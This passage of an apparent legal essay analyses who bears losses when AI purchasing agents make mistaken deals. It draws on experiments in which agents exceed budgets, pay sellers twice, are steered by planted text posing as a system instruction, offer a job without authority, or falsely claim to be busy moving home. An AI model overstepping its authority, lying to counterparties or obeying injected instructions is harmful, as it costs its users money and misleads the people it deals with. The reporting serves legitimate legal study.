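Cheong and Zou would rely on statutes against unconscionable dealing. The traditional equitable doctrine doesn't solve the problem, because it usually requires one side to have known of the other's special weakness. But the Australian Consumer Law lets a court examine a firm's whole "system of conduct", and the American Uniform Commercial Code lets it weigh how a deal came about against how harsh the terms are. Rules like the Australian one could apply to a firm that regularly used agents to exploit other people's faulty listings, but they would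 probably do little about a single purchase of $4 pumps.

### If the agent's log shows that the price looks wrong

Suppose the agent logged "price is 99% below other listings, possibly an error" and then ordered the pumps. The supplier will argue that the manufacturer knew the price was a mistake.

If a human buyer had written that line, the supplier would win, because agency law treats a principal as knowing what its agent learns on the job. A firm therefore can't avoid knowledge by leaving it to its staff. But the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* treats a program as an instrument, and the owner of an instrument such as a thermometer isn't assumed to know its reading before looking at it.

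The best argument for treating a firm as knowing what its agent's log records is that a firm could otherwise gain a legal advantage by replacing its buyer with software. A purchase with a warning in the file would be void if a clerk made it but binding if an agent did. The manufacturer also chose the agent, gave it the job and kept the pumps.

There are two practical objections to voiding a contract because of a warning in the agent's log. What a language model writes about a purchase may not reflect why it made the purchase, so the warning isn't good evidence of a decision to exploit the supplier. Firms would also turn off the logs or tell their agents not to comment on prices.

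A court can avoid both problems by treating the log as evidence of what information was available. It would ask whether a reasonable buyer with the same information would have realised that $4 was an error. The line about other listings helps the supplier because it proves that the prices could be compared, whether or not a program can know anything. Deleting the line wouldn't help the manufacturer much, since the other listings would still exist. This approach is close to Lord Mance's test and to the American standard of "reason to know".

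The court should also limit relief to errors that a person would find obvious. An agent that compares thousands of price lists might flag a pump priced 8% below cost, which no human buyer would notice. The law generally lets buyers keep bargains they found by working harder than the seller. The agent's warning is also weak evidence that the buyer knew of a mistake if the agent attaches one to every third purchase.

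The position is clearer if a person saw the warning. If an employee read it at midnight and let the order go through at two, the manufacturer knew, even under the majority's rule in *Quoine*, which covers anything a person learns before the contract. A manager who switched off such warnings after the first few to avoid hearing about them has probably shut his eyes to the obvious, which Singapore law treats as knowledge.

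Imputing an agent's knowledge to its firm could also hurt the party that made the mistake. If the log for the valves contains the line "ordering 10,000 instead of 1,000 to secure supply", the supplier could argue that the manufacturer knew the quantity and so wasn't mistaken. That would take the defence of mistake away from the firms whose agents depart furthest from their instructions. It would be fairer to ask what the people at the manufacturer believed, and their recorded instruction to buy 1,000 is good evidence of that.

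### Article 8 of the Model Law

Under Article 7 of the Model Law, the order counts as the manufacturer's own, however surprising it was. But under Article 8, which was written for this kind of dispute, the other party "is not entitled to rely on that action" if two conditions are met and the parties haven't agreed otherwise.

The first condition is that the party whose system acted "could not reasonably have expected the action". A court decides this objectively, as of when the system acted. UNCITRAL suggests looking at the type of transaction, the nature and purpose of the contract and the parties' past dealings. Information the party received about how its system worked may also matter, if the party could understand it. During the drafting, an unexpected action was described as one that the party, had it known from the outset, would have refused or accepted only on fundamentally different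 terms.

This condition is hard to apply to AI agents, the systems the drafters mainly had in mind, because users know that agents sometimes act strangely. If "expected" covers errors in general, users of unreliable agents could never meet the condition, and only users of dependable software would have a remedy. The sensible reading is that the condition requires only that a party could not have expected this particular kind of action. A manufacturer could expect its agent to pick a slightly more expensive valve, but could hardly expect it to order ten times the quantity unless it had done so the month before.

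The second condition is that the other party knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that the first did not expect the action. UNCITRAL explains that a court may find either actual knowledge or what "a reasonable person in the same situation" would have known. For the $4 pumps, the result depends on what "the same situation" means. If it means a buyer who was asleep while an agent did the work, nobody would have known, and the supplier faces the outcome Low and Mik feared. If it means a buyer looking at the listing the agent acted on, the error is obvious and the manufacturer can't keep the pumps. The text doesn't settle which reading is correct, but the second is better, because the first would let every user of software pass the test by being asleep, which would defeat the purpose of the article.

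Article 8 is wider than the Singapore rule in other ways. It covers programming and transmission errors, outside interference, and systems that work as designed but produce something unexpected, so the majority's distinction between mistakes about terms and mistakes about background doesn't arise. A party relying on it needn't show sharp practice by the other side. Article 8 doesn't cover a person's own typing error on a website, which falls under Article 14 of the Electronic Communications Convention.

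Article 8 of the Model Law is optional and appears in square brackets. Some drafters thought it unnecessary because existing law on mistake could cover these cases, and they feared it might interfere with basic national legal concepts and trade customs. It also departs from UNCITRAL's usual practice of applying the same rules whatever medium the parties use, since it may excuse a firm for an agent's error but not for the same error made by a clerk on paper. Other drafters thought it could still be useful where national law was undeveloped.

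Article 8 would add little in a country with a law like the American one, because the "reason to know" standard already covers most of the same cases. It would change more in Singapore, where it could have given Quoine's customers an argument. B2C2 could have answered that Quoine's terms made trades irreversible, so the parties had "otherwise agreed". Article 8 also leaves in place any exchange rule for reversing erroneous trades.

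### Section 10 of UETA

The American statute on electronic transactions, the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), has a narrower rule. Section 10 applies when a change or error in an electronic record occurs "in a transmission between parties". The official comments give an example very like the valve order, in which a buyer orders 100 widgets and its own computer system turns the order into 1,000. Under the comments, that is a change, and it would be an error if the buyer typed 1,000 by accident. Section 10 covers both.

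Its first rule covers firms that have agreed on a way to catch errors. The West Virginia Legislature's *Effect of change or error* allows a party that followed the agreed procedure to avoid the faulty record if the other party didn't follow it and would have caught the error by doing so. Suppose the manufacturer and the supplier had agreed that the supplier would send back any order above $12,000 for confirmation. If the supplier skipped that step, the manufacturer could avoid the order for 10,000. If the supplier sent the request and the manufacturer ignored it, the manufacturer could not. This puts the loss on whoever neglected the check, which is probably the fairest result in this area, but it works only for firms that agreed on a check beforehand.

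The Massachusetts version of the second rule, printed by Counsel Stack, lets an individual avoid the effect of an error made in dealing with someone else's electronic agent if that agent gave no chance to prevent or correct it. The person must promptly report the error, follow the seller's reasonable instructions to return or destroy what they received, and not have benefited from it. The standard example is a shopper who types 11 instead of 1 on a site without a confirmation page. The District of Columbia version, on Justia, adds that the parties can't vary this rule by agreement, so a shop can't remove the protection in its terms.

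The rule fits badly when a shopping agent makes the error, because the statute refers to an error "made by the individual". A shopper could reply that the law treats the agent's acts as hers, so it should treat the agent's errors as hers too. But most shops show a page for reviewing the order, and an agent that clicks through it has had a chance to correct the error. Stanford Law School asks whether users could then undo an agent's purchases until they had a chance to review them, and for how long. In January 2025, it described these provisions as largely untested.

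The parties' contract and other law, including the law of mistake, govern any other error. So section 10 would not decide the case of the $4 pumps, or the valve case if the parties had not agreed on a procedure.

### Who pays for the valves

The valve order is a harder case than the pump order because its price was reasonable and only the quantity was wrong. Whether the supplier could have noticed the mistake depends on whether it knew this customer. The table assumes that the supplier's software, not a clerk, accepted the order.

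| Rule | What a new customer owes | What a customer who usually buys 1,000 owes |
|---|---|---|
| *Quoine* majority | $30,000 | $30,000, unless a person at the supplier knew |
| Lord Mance's test | $30,000 | probably $30,000 |
| *Restatement*, sections 153 and 154 | $30,000, unless that would be unconscionable | probably nothing |
| Model Law Article 8 | $30,000 | probably nothing |

If the manufacturer is a new customer, it pays under all of the rules, because the supplier has no past orders to make it suspicious. The manufacturer's only realistic defense is the American exception for unconscionable results. A $27,000 loss on the unwanted valves is a weak case for relief because a manufacturer can usually survive it. A court could also find under section 154 that a firm takes the risk when it runs an agent without a spending limit. An order for 100,000 valves that would bankrupt the firm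 is a better case, especially if the firm cancelled before the supplier had bought anything. Section 158 of the same *Restatement* lets a court protect the supplier's reliance as a condition of relief, so the manufacturer might be able to cancel and pay only reliance damages.

The rules give different results for the established customer. The order's unusual size, which would already count against a claim of apparent authority, is probably enough of a warning under the *Restatement* and Article 8. Lord Mance's test requires more, and a reasonable trader could think that the customer had won a large contract of its own rather than made a gross error. If the manufacturer wins, it escapes the whole order, including the 1,000 valves it wanted, and the supplier bears the full $20,000. Agency law would let the supplier hold the manufacturer to the smaller order, which seems fairer.

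Both agency law and the law of mistake depend here on what the supplier could have realised, but they put the burden of proof on different sides. A supplier that relies on apparent authority has to prove that it reasonably believed the agent could buy 10,000 valves. A manufacturer that pleads mistake has to prove that the supplier should have known something was wrong. Firms that have traded only two or three times will often have too little order history to prove either point, so the manufacturer might owe $3,000 under the first rule and $30,000 under the second. UNCITRAL notes that Article 8 leaves the burden of proof to national law, so adopting the article would not remove that difference.

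## How often agents make deals their users would reject

Article 8 of the Model Law and the rule on apparent authority both depend on what people could reasonably expect of an agent, which depends partly on how often agents make mistakes. If agents got one order in five wrong, suppliers could not safely rely on a surprising order, and users could not claim to be surprised by a mistake. If agents got one in 10,000 wrong, holding users to every order would cost most of them almost nothing.

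A user may want to reject a deal because the agent broke an instruction, as it did with the valves, which raises questions of authority and mistake. An agent can also follow its instructions and still make a poor bargain, such as paying $11.90 a valve under a $12 limit when another supplier charged $10. Courts rarely undo a contract because it was a poor bargain, so that user is bound under almost every view except the one that requires a person to assent. The seller may also have tricked the agent, which can let the buyer cancel for misrepresentation. Experiments have found all of these failures, at very different rates.

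### Breaking an instruction

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine language models haggle with one another over real products, from electronics to cars and houses. The buyer's agent had a budget and was told to refuse anything above it. The seller's agent knew the wholesale cost and was told not to sell below it. Seven of the models exceeded the buyer's budget in fewer than 5% of cases, but GPT-3.5 did so in 6.3% and the small model Qwen2.5-7B in 11.8%. As sellers, the same two models sold below cost in 5.8% and 7.9% of cases.

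Agents overspent only when their budget was below the retail price. One of these budgets was 20% below the wholesale cost, so the only correct response was to walk away. The figures therefore probably overstate the risk in an ordinary purchase.

A supply contract is closer to the valve order. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations in which a buyer's agent and a seller's agent had to agree on a quantity and a total payment. Both agents had instructions to reject any contract that would lose money. In the main experiment, nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba negotiated against copies of themselves. The weakest tier of models accepted loss-making contracts in 19.2% of negotiations, the middle tier in 0.6% and the strongest tier in none.

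Nearly all the losses came from two older models that don't reason step by step before answering. GPT-4o-mini made a loss-making deal in 36.2% of its negotiations and Qwen2.5-14B in 20%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, a reasoning model in the same weak tier, did so in 2.9%. In about four-fifths of the bad contracts, the buyer's agent overestimated what the goods would earn and agreed to pay more than they would actually earn. A few lines of code could have caught this by recalculating the profit before the agent accepted. A court might reasonably hold the lack of such a check against a firm that pleads mistake.

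Real instructions are vaguer than "never accept a loss". *ComboShoppingBench* (2026) tested 22 agent set-ups on 291 tasks that involved filling a shopping basket and applying coupons. The agents kept to a stated maximum 85% of the time and to a stated range 87% of the time. When the shopper asked to spend "around" some amount, only 49% of the baskets fell within the range the test allowed, and 36% cost too little. A court would ask what a reasonable assistant would have understood by "around $100". Plenty of shoppers would be happy with a basket that came to $70, so an agent can fail this test without exceeding its authority.

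Choosing a single product is much easier for agents. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) tested agents in a mock online shop, telling them to stay within a budget or to choose a particular colour or brand. The newest models that year made almost no errors.

The most recent test is also the most encouraging on budgets. *Agent Money Benchmark* (Chen, Hsieh and Fu, 2026) gave 12 models, including current ones such as Claude Fable 5.2, a wallet of digital dollars and 80 tasks that involved buying data from simulated sellers. Software checked the payments against the sellers' quotes, the data delivered and the agent's expense report. Seven of the 12 models passed all 27 tasks that mainly tested budgets. GPT-6 Luna, the cheapest to run, failed seven of them.

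These results affect how Article 8 applies. A firm that used one of the better models can fairly say it didn't expect the agent to ignore a clearly stated budget, but a firm that saved money by choosing a model known to fail a quarter of budget tasks can hardly say so.

Budget limits are easy to test because they are numbers, but an agent can also do something nobody thought to forbid. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a Claude model ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office, selling real goods to staff. When an employee reported shoplifting, the agent offered that employee a job as its security officer at $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage. Nobody had given it authority to hire. An employee who knew about the experiment could not reasonably have believed the offer, but a stranger who had seen the agent place orders and pay suppliers might have had a case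 for apparent authority.

### Poor bargains that the instructions allowed

A generous spending limit can lead to a worse price. Zhu and colleagues told buyers' agents not to reveal their budgets unless necessary, but many did so as soon as the seller asked. Some sellers then raised their price towards that figure, and some buyers' agents accepted more than the retail price. Agents with large budgets also tended to accept the first offer within budget, even when they hadn't revealed the figure. The average discount was almost nine percentage points smaller at the highest budget than at the lowest. The manufacturer's $12 limit on valves might therefore protect it from a disastrous deal but still make it pay more on every order.

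Agents also miss better offers. In the mock shop, Allouah and colleagues showed agents eight products that were identical except that one was slightly cheaper, without telling them to look for the lowest price. GPT-4.1 missed the cheaper one about 9% of the time. The older Claude Sonnet 3.5 missed a 1% discount more than 63% of the time. Both kinds of error became rarer as the price gap grew.

A product's position on the page affected the agents' choices more than it should have. Estimates by Allouah and colleagues imply that moving a product from the bottom row to the top multiplied its odds of selection by about 3.4 for Claude Sonnet 4, 2.8 for GPT-4.1 and 1.4 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Telling the agent to ignore position made little difference. The models also preferred different columns, so a shop can't correct for this by rearranging the page.

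Agents can make worse deals when they have more options. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft simulation, gave each of 100 customers and 300 businesses its own agent. A customer might want certain dishes from a restaurant with outdoor seating, at the lowest price. The best agents came close to the ideal result when the system showed them the three best matches, but when they had to search for themselves, they did worse the more results they saw. With 100 results instead of three, the customers' total benefit fell by 4% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 set to minimal reasoning and 65% for Claude Sonnet 4. Agents also tended to take the first proposal they received, so replying quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times as much advantage as making a better offer.

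Hardly any legal rule helps these customers. The restaurant that replied first did nothing wrong and couldn't have known that a better one was about to reply, so it had no way to notice a mistake. The agent had authority to make the purchase, and a log would show nothing unusual. The customer's only possible complaint is against whoever supplied the agent.

Agents sometimes pay a fair price for goods their users have no use for. In Project Deal, the office marketplace in which Claude agents traded employees' belongings, one participant's agent bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned. The agent had worked out his taste correctly from an interview of less than ten minutes. The seller had no way to know about the other snowboard, so in an ordinary sale the buyer would have to keep the second one unless contracts require a person's assent.

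Most participants were content, though. They rated individual deals at around 4 for fairness, where 4 meant fair to both sides, and 46% said they would pay for such a service. They were volunteers from an AI company spending their employer's money, so other people might be less satisfied.

### Agents that sellers steer

One added sentence in a product listing can offset a price increase of about a fifth. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, showed models pairs of headphones or coffee machines matched on price, ratings and specifications, and added a sentence such as "Chosen by over 1,000 customers" to one of them. They then raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. Over 113,472 trials, mostly with older models, six of the sentences each led models to choose the product at least 95% of the time at equal prices, but the price premiums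 they offset ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%. With the strongest sentence, a model might still recommend $100 headphones half the time at about $121.

Some of those sentences give the agent useful information if they are true. But one of the largest premiums came from saying "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" instead of "1 out of 10 buyers returns it", which is the same fact. If a seller invents its 10,000 customers, the buyer can plead misrepresentation, and a court can treat the agent's reliance on the lie as the buyer's own, as it would with a human purchasing clerk. The buyer has no such remedy when the seller only rewords a true statement. Sellers can also automate the rewording. When Allouah and colleagues had an AI agent rewrite product descriptions to appeal to AI buyers, a single rewrite produced a significant gain in market share in a quarter of their experiments.

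Other tactics fit existing law badly. Bansal and colleagues planted listings with fake Michelin awards and invented reviews, which are plain lies. They also planted text, disguised as a system instruction, directing customers' agents to choose one restaurant regardless of what else they found. This instruction isn't a false statement about the food, so misrepresentation is an awkward fit. Hacker and Holweg's exception for counterparties who act in bad faith would cover it more naturally.

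Chen and colleagues tested dishonest sellers directly. Some quoted more than their listed price, and others asked for a second payment for data the agent had already bought. Across the 12 models, agents accepted the inflated quotes in 60 of 343 encounters and paid the second time in 52 of 108. Six of the models show how little one skill says about the other:

| Model | Budget tasks passed | Tasks with seller traps passed | Share of all 80 tasks with a payment or budget error |
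|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 100% | 96% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 100% | 96% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 100% | 27% | 15% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 85% | 35% | 35% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74% | 8% | 33% |

Claude Sonnet 5.5 never failed a budget task, but it paid again all nine times a seller asked it to. Claude Opus 5.5, from the same company, refused all nine times. A spending cap would not have revealed this difference, because the repeated charges fit within the budget.

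In one task, it is less obvious that the client would have objected. Each model had already spent $0.012 when a seller asked for another $0.001 for a document the model had already bought. Sonnet paid and finished at $0.013. Opus refused, bought the document from another seller for $0.010, and finished at $0.022. Chen and colleagues count Sonnet's run as a failure and Opus's as a success, although Sonnet's client spent less. A client might well prefer Sonnet on that task, but few firms would want a buyer that routinely pays twice. The client could probably recover the second payment as money paid by mistake. An overpayment on an inflated quote within the budget is harder to recover, because the agent agreed to the price.

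People also manipulate agents. In the first phase of Project Vend, staff goaded the shop's agent into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. In the second phase, with newer Claude models and better tools, the shop mostly stopped losing money. Anthropic had also added a second agent as chief executive to impose discipline, but it approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. When an engineer asked to buy a large amount of onions in January at a price fixed in advance, the chief executive proposed 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, with one side paying the other the difference from the actual price. Both agents were ready to go ahead when another employee pointed out that a 1958 federal law bans onion futures.

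A court would refuse to enforce the onion contract anyway, so the episode is more relevant to the conditions for enforcement. If a statute required someone to confirm large orders, firms might want a second AI agent to do it. Anthropic says the AI chief executive's failings came partly from running on the same underlying model as the shopkeeper and sharing its blind spots.

An agent can also mislead the other side without being told to. In Project Deal, one agent falsely explained a slow reply by saying it had been busy moving into a new home. This didn't matter because the deal was for a free day out with a dog. But if a seller's agent invented a rival bid, the buyer might be able to cancel the deal, even if the seller never lied.

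### Whether better models get better deals

Anthropic ran its marketplace four times, and participants didn't learn until the end that the agents' model had varied. In two of the runs, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's strongest model, or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Opus agents completed about two more deals per person than Haiku agents. For the same item, Opus sellers got $2.68 more on average and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less. The median price was $12. Opus sold a folding bike for $65 in one run, and Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38 in another.

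The participants hardly noticed the difference between the models, rating the fairness of deals at 4.05 when Opus had made them and 4.06 when Haiku had. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results, a split that could easily be due to chance.

Other studies partly agree. In Zhu and colleagues' negotiations, buyers with a weaker agent paid 1% to 2% more than buyers with a strong one, and sellers with a weaker agent earned 9.5% less on average. Liang and Xu found that GPT-5.2 earned $931 on average when it sold to the smaller GPT-5-mini, while GPT-5-mini earned $680 when the roles were reversed. But strength didn't decide who did better when the models came from different companies. Alibaba's top model, Qwen3-Max, kept 27% of the gains when it sold to its American rivals, compared with 48% for Gemini-3-Pro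 and 43% for GPT-5.2 in the same role.

Instructions can matter more than the model. Liang and Xu told each agent how much delay would cost its side, and that setting accounted for 90% of the variation their design could explain in how the gains were divided. Anthropic found that telling an agent to bargain hard made no significant difference. These findings may be compatible, since Anthropic's participants mostly told their agents what tone to take, while Liang and Xu changed the numbers the agent had to weigh.

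Contract law doesn't require the parties to be equally skilled, and a firm with a good lawyer may keep the terms its lawyer wins. Refusing to enforce deals between unequal agents would penalize sellers for gaining a few dollars, as people have always done by haggling. But someone with a poor lawyer often finds out eventually, whereas users of the weaker agent, Haiku, were as satisfied as everyone else. If users can't tell a weak agent from a strong one, they won't switch, and competition won't close the gap. Publishing agents' test results would help more than any rule about enforcement. Courts have a stronger case for stepping in when one side supplies both agents, as a marketplace might, and keeps the better one for itself.

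### From experiments to live orders

None of these experiments risked anything like $110,000 of real money on a single order. Nobody actually sold the cars and houses in Zhu and colleagues' negotiations, the median price in Project Deal was $12, and many of the payments in Chen and colleagues' test were a fraction of a cent. Larger sums would attract more determined cheats, but they would also make firms more careful. Liang and Xu deliberately left out the approval steps and cost checks that companies add to their purchasing systems, so their loss rates are for models without those safeguards. Chen and colleagues work for BlockRun, which sells access to the models they tested, and they ran each task only once per model.

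Five of the 12 models in that test made no payment or budget errors in 80 tasks, but that sample is too small to rule out a true error rate of 3% or 4%. At that rate, a procurement agent making 12,000 purchases in a weekend would make about 400 bad payments. However, about a third of the tasks contained traps, which ordinary suppliers set less often.

The models in the 2025 studies have since been replaced, and the newer ones generally do better. In Chen and colleagues' test, Claude Fable 5.1 passed 77% of the tasks with seller traps and Fable 5.2 passed 96%. An update can also change an agent's behavior without improving it. Allouah and colleagues found that the preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash favored the bottom row of the page, while the official release favored the top. If a customer changes its agent's model, a supplier that has filled thirty sensible orders from that agent has less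 reason to trust the next one, and the supplier usually can't see the change.

Evidence from live commerce consists mostly of warnings. *Banks warn AI shopping agents could increase risk of scams* (Revell, 2026) reports that a group of global banks fears agents could expose card details and weaken payment security. According to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026), a bank may see what a shopping agent spent but not what the shopper authorised. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) reports that Google's payment protocol records what each party was shown but doesn't settle who pays for a purchase the user never approved.

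A more useful measure would compare the rate of returns and disputes for orders placed by agents with the rate for orders people place themselves. Card networks and large shops are well placed to collect this data, at least where they can tell that an agent placed the order. The measure would still miss customers whose agents paid 2% too much, because those customers have no reason to complain.

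## Whether consumers need a different rule

Suppose a traveller in Lyon asks the shopping assistant on her phone to arrange a weekend in Rome next month, with flights and a hotel for no more than €600. Overnight it books a €300 flight and a €480 hotel room, both non-refundable, and charges her card €780. She finds out the next morning. The prices are normal, and neither the airline nor the hotel knew about her limit.

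If she were a company, most of the rules on authority and mistake would bind her to both bookings. But she is a consumer, and consumers can already get out of some deals that would bind a firm.

### Why she is not like the valve manufacturer

Much of the case for binding the manufacturer rested on control, since it could have set a spending limit outside the AI model. The traveller has only the settings her app offers, and if they don't include a hard spending limit, all she can do is type "no more than €600". The manufacturer can also test several models, agree on a checking procedure with its suppliers and offset one bad order with the savings from a thousand good ones. The traveller books perhaps two trips a year, so she has little to offset a bad booking.

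Her assistant may not be working only for her, either. Busch (2026), in *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection*, warns that an agent run by a merchant has an incentive to steer purchases towards the merchant's own products, possibly without the consumer noticing. Commissions create a similar incentive. If the assistant's provider earns 10% on hotel bookings, it makes €48 on the €480 room and would have made €30 on a €300 one. A ranking that favours high commissions would lead the assistant to overspend even if nobody told it to.

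But the consumer, not the hotel, chose to use an assistant, and a four-room guesthouse may be less able to bear the loss than she is. Her weak position is therefore a better argument for sparing her the loss than for making the hotel bear it. The company that provided the assistant is the obvious alternative.

### Fourteen days to change your mind

*Checklist Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, describes the EU right of withdrawal as a right to cancel a purchase within 14 days for any reason. The right comes from the 2011 Consumer Rights Directive and covers most online purchases. For goods, the 14 days run from delivery. The seller refunds the price and the standard delivery charge, and the buyer usually pays the return postage.

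If the assistant had bought her the wrong jacket, this right would solve the problem without her having to prove what she had typed or that the assistant had misread it.

The directive's right to withdraw doesn't cover goods that sellers can't easily resell, such as made-to-measure clothes and food that spoils. It also excludes hotel rooms, car hire and leisure services booked for particular dates, since a room left empty on Friday can't be sold on Saturday, and it doesn't apply to passenger transport at all. Travellers therefore can't use it to cancel a hotel or transport booking, even though non-refundable travel is one of the areas where an assistant's mistake is likely to be expensive.

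Another rule in the directive does apply to both the flight and the room. An online seller must ensure that the consumer explicitly acknowledges the obligation to pay when ordering, and any order button must make that obligation clear. Otherwise, the order doesn't bind the consumer. Busch notes that it remains unresolved whether an agent can give this acknowledgement for its user.

If the assistant clicked a correctly labelled button on the airline's page, a court would probably find that the airline had met its obligation. An order sent directly from one program to another, without a page or button, is riskier for the seller. A court that required a human acknowledgement would release consumers from every such order, a result close to Toomey's view that a contract needs human assent.

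EU payment law might also help. Under the 2015 Payment Services Directive, a payer can ask the bank within eight weeks to refund a card payment if they approved it without knowing the exact amount and it was more than they could reasonably have expected. The traveller could argue that she approved a trip of up to €600 in advance, but the bank would answer that her assistant approved exactly €780.

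### Unfair terms

Under a 1993 directive, European courts can strike out a standard term that, contrary to good faith, creates a significant imbalance to the consumer's disadvantage. The rest of the contract usually stands. Courts can't use this power to review a price the seller stated clearly, so it wouldn't affect the €780. They could review the non-refundable term, but a hotel that also offered a refundable room at a higher price would have a good defence.

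The directive is more useful against the assistant's provider. Hoffman points out that AI companies disclaim everything in their terms, which is a serious obstacle for the valve manufacturer. But a European court could well refuse to apply a term that excluded all liability to a consumer for the assistant's purchases.

Agents that negotiate create a new difficulty, because the directive covers only terms that the parties did not negotiate individually. Suppose the assistant had asked for free cancellation, accepted a €10 discount instead, and never told the traveller. The hotel could argue that her side had negotiated the cancellation term, so no court could review it under the directive. Courts should be reluctant to accept this argument, because the exception makes sense for a consumer who knew about a term and bargained over it, and she did neither.

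### Chargebacks and Regulation E

American law has no general right to withdraw from an online purchase. The Federal Trade Commission's three-day cooling-off rule covers door-to-door and similar sales. Air travel is an exception, because a Department of Transportation rule requires airlines either to hold a fare for 24 hours or to let the passenger cancel within that time without penalty, if the booking is made at least a week before departure. An American traveller who noticed the booking at breakfast could probably get a refund for the flight but not for the hotel.

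To recover the hotel payment, she might try a chargeback, in which the card issuer reverses a payment and recovers the money from the merchant's bank. Federal law lets credit card customers dispute certain billing errors, including goods that did not arrive as agreed, and the card networks' rules add other grounds. These work well when a hotel has closed but do little when it will provide exactly the room the assistant booked, on terms the hotel disclosed.

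She could also argue that the charge was unauthorised, which would limit her liability to $50. But a credit card charge is unauthorised only if the person who made it had no actual, implied or apparent authority, and the cardholder got no benefit from it. A traveller who stores her card in the assistant gives hotels good reason to think it is allowed to use the card.

Regulation E, which implements the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978, covers debit cards and bank transfers. Its definition of an unauthorised transfer depends on actual authority, and she never authorised more than €600. But the definition excludes transfers by anyone to whom the consumer gave the card, code or other means of access, until she tells the bank that this person may no longer use it. Under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary, a consumer is fully liable when someone she allowed to make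 transfers, such as a family member or co-worker, exceeds that permission.

Even if she points out that software isn't a "person", the bank can defeat her claim by replying that she gave the access to the AI company, which is legally a person, or that she made the transfer herself with a tool.

Her best argument comes from payment tokens like Mastercard's, which tie each agent to one user. The regulation defines an access device as something the consumer may use to start a transfer. If only the agent can use the token, it is arguably not an access device, and the exclusion for people to whom she gave such a device doesn't apply. The dispute would then depend on the agent's actual authority, and her recorded €600 limit would be good evidence of the scope of that authority.

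The same exclusion produces odd results with fraud. If a criminal tricks a consumer's assistant into revealing her debit card number and spends her money, the transfer is probably unauthorised, because the commentary treats transfers as unauthorised when someone obtained the consumer's access details by fraud. If hidden text on a web page makes the assistant itself pay the criminal, the bank can argue that the payment came from software she had given access to. Her loss is the same in both cases, and a regulator could settle the point by adding an example to the commentary.

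### The European Law Institute's model rules

The European Law Institute's *ELI Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants for Consumer Contracts* (2025) are the most developed proposed rules for consumers who contract through AI agents. The institute is a non-profit that drafts proposals for lawmakers, so the rules have no legal force unless lawmakers adopt them. They cover how companies should design and supply assistants, the contracts consumers make with them, and the provider's liability to third parties. Businesses' duties vary with their size.

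The European Law Institute's DACC Model Rules separate two contracts, as Marie Jull Sørensen, one of the four lawyers who led the drafting, explained at a seminar described in *ELI DACC Model Rules Webinar II*. One is between the consumer and the company that supplies the assistant, and the other is between the consumer and the business she buys from with the assistant's help. When a traveller books a hotel through an assistant, the hotel's customer is therefore the traveller, not the assistant or its provider.

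Article 6 requires the provider to give the consumer control before that second contract exists, by building in a confirmation model or an objection model, or by letting her opt out entirely. In a confirmation model, the assistant waits for her approval before it commits her, so she would have seen €780 on the screen and refused. In an objection model, the assistant tells her what it is about to do and goes ahead unless she stops it, which would have helped only if the time for objecting had lasted until breakfast.

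Confirming purchases is much less of a burden for a consumer than for a firm whose agent makes 12,000 purchases in a weekend. Most people could review every purchase over €100, and an objection model would be enough for groceries. Copying Article 6 would also carry less legal risk for American states than adopting a rule on enforcement. Article 6 puts a duty on the assistant's provider and doesn't invalidate a contract because no human reviewed it, a ground that E-SIGN forbids.

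Articles 12 and 15 deal with conflicts of interest, such as the commission on the hotel room. Telling her about the commission would help only a little, because she would have a reason to be suspicious but no way to know whether a particular recommendation was honest. In the experiments with Opus and Haiku, people hardly noticed when a weaker agent was bargaining for them.

If the assistant went beyond a clear limit, her natural claim is against the provider under the first contract. EU law already gives consumers remedies for faulty digital services, starting with repair and then a price reduction or cancellation. A price reduction on a €10 monthly subscription is nearly worthless to someone who has lost €180, so she needs damages, which that law mostly leaves to each country. The European Law Institute is also working with UNCITRAL on standard contract terms that providers could adopt without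 waiting for legislation. That project should run until March 2027, according to the institute's *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting and Digital Assistants*.

### The Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a regulation that would replace the 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices. Christoph Busch, who also helped lead the work on the institute's model rules, had been asking for the act to cover AI agents since at least 2025 (Tamim, 2025, *Paper Calls for Digital Fairness Act to Regulate Agentic AI*).

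The EU's proposed Digital Fairness Act contains at least some of what Busch wanted. In *Digitalregeln* (2026), a set of expert comments by Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues, he says that its rules on shopping agents should keep consumers in control of automated purchases, and that they fill a gap left by the Digital Services Act and AI Act. He has promoted the idea, so he isn't a neutral judge of it. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) leaves open whether the proposal gives people who use AI agents a high level of protection.

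The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that Article 10 of the Act would forbid traders to run online interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, or otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour. Busch had complained that EU law protects people, but not the agents acting for them, from manipulative design. Hidden text that hijacks an assistant deceives software rather than a person, but the ban on distorting economic behaviour might still cover it because it changes what the person buys. The Commission could fine firms up to 6% of worldwide turnover for some infringements.

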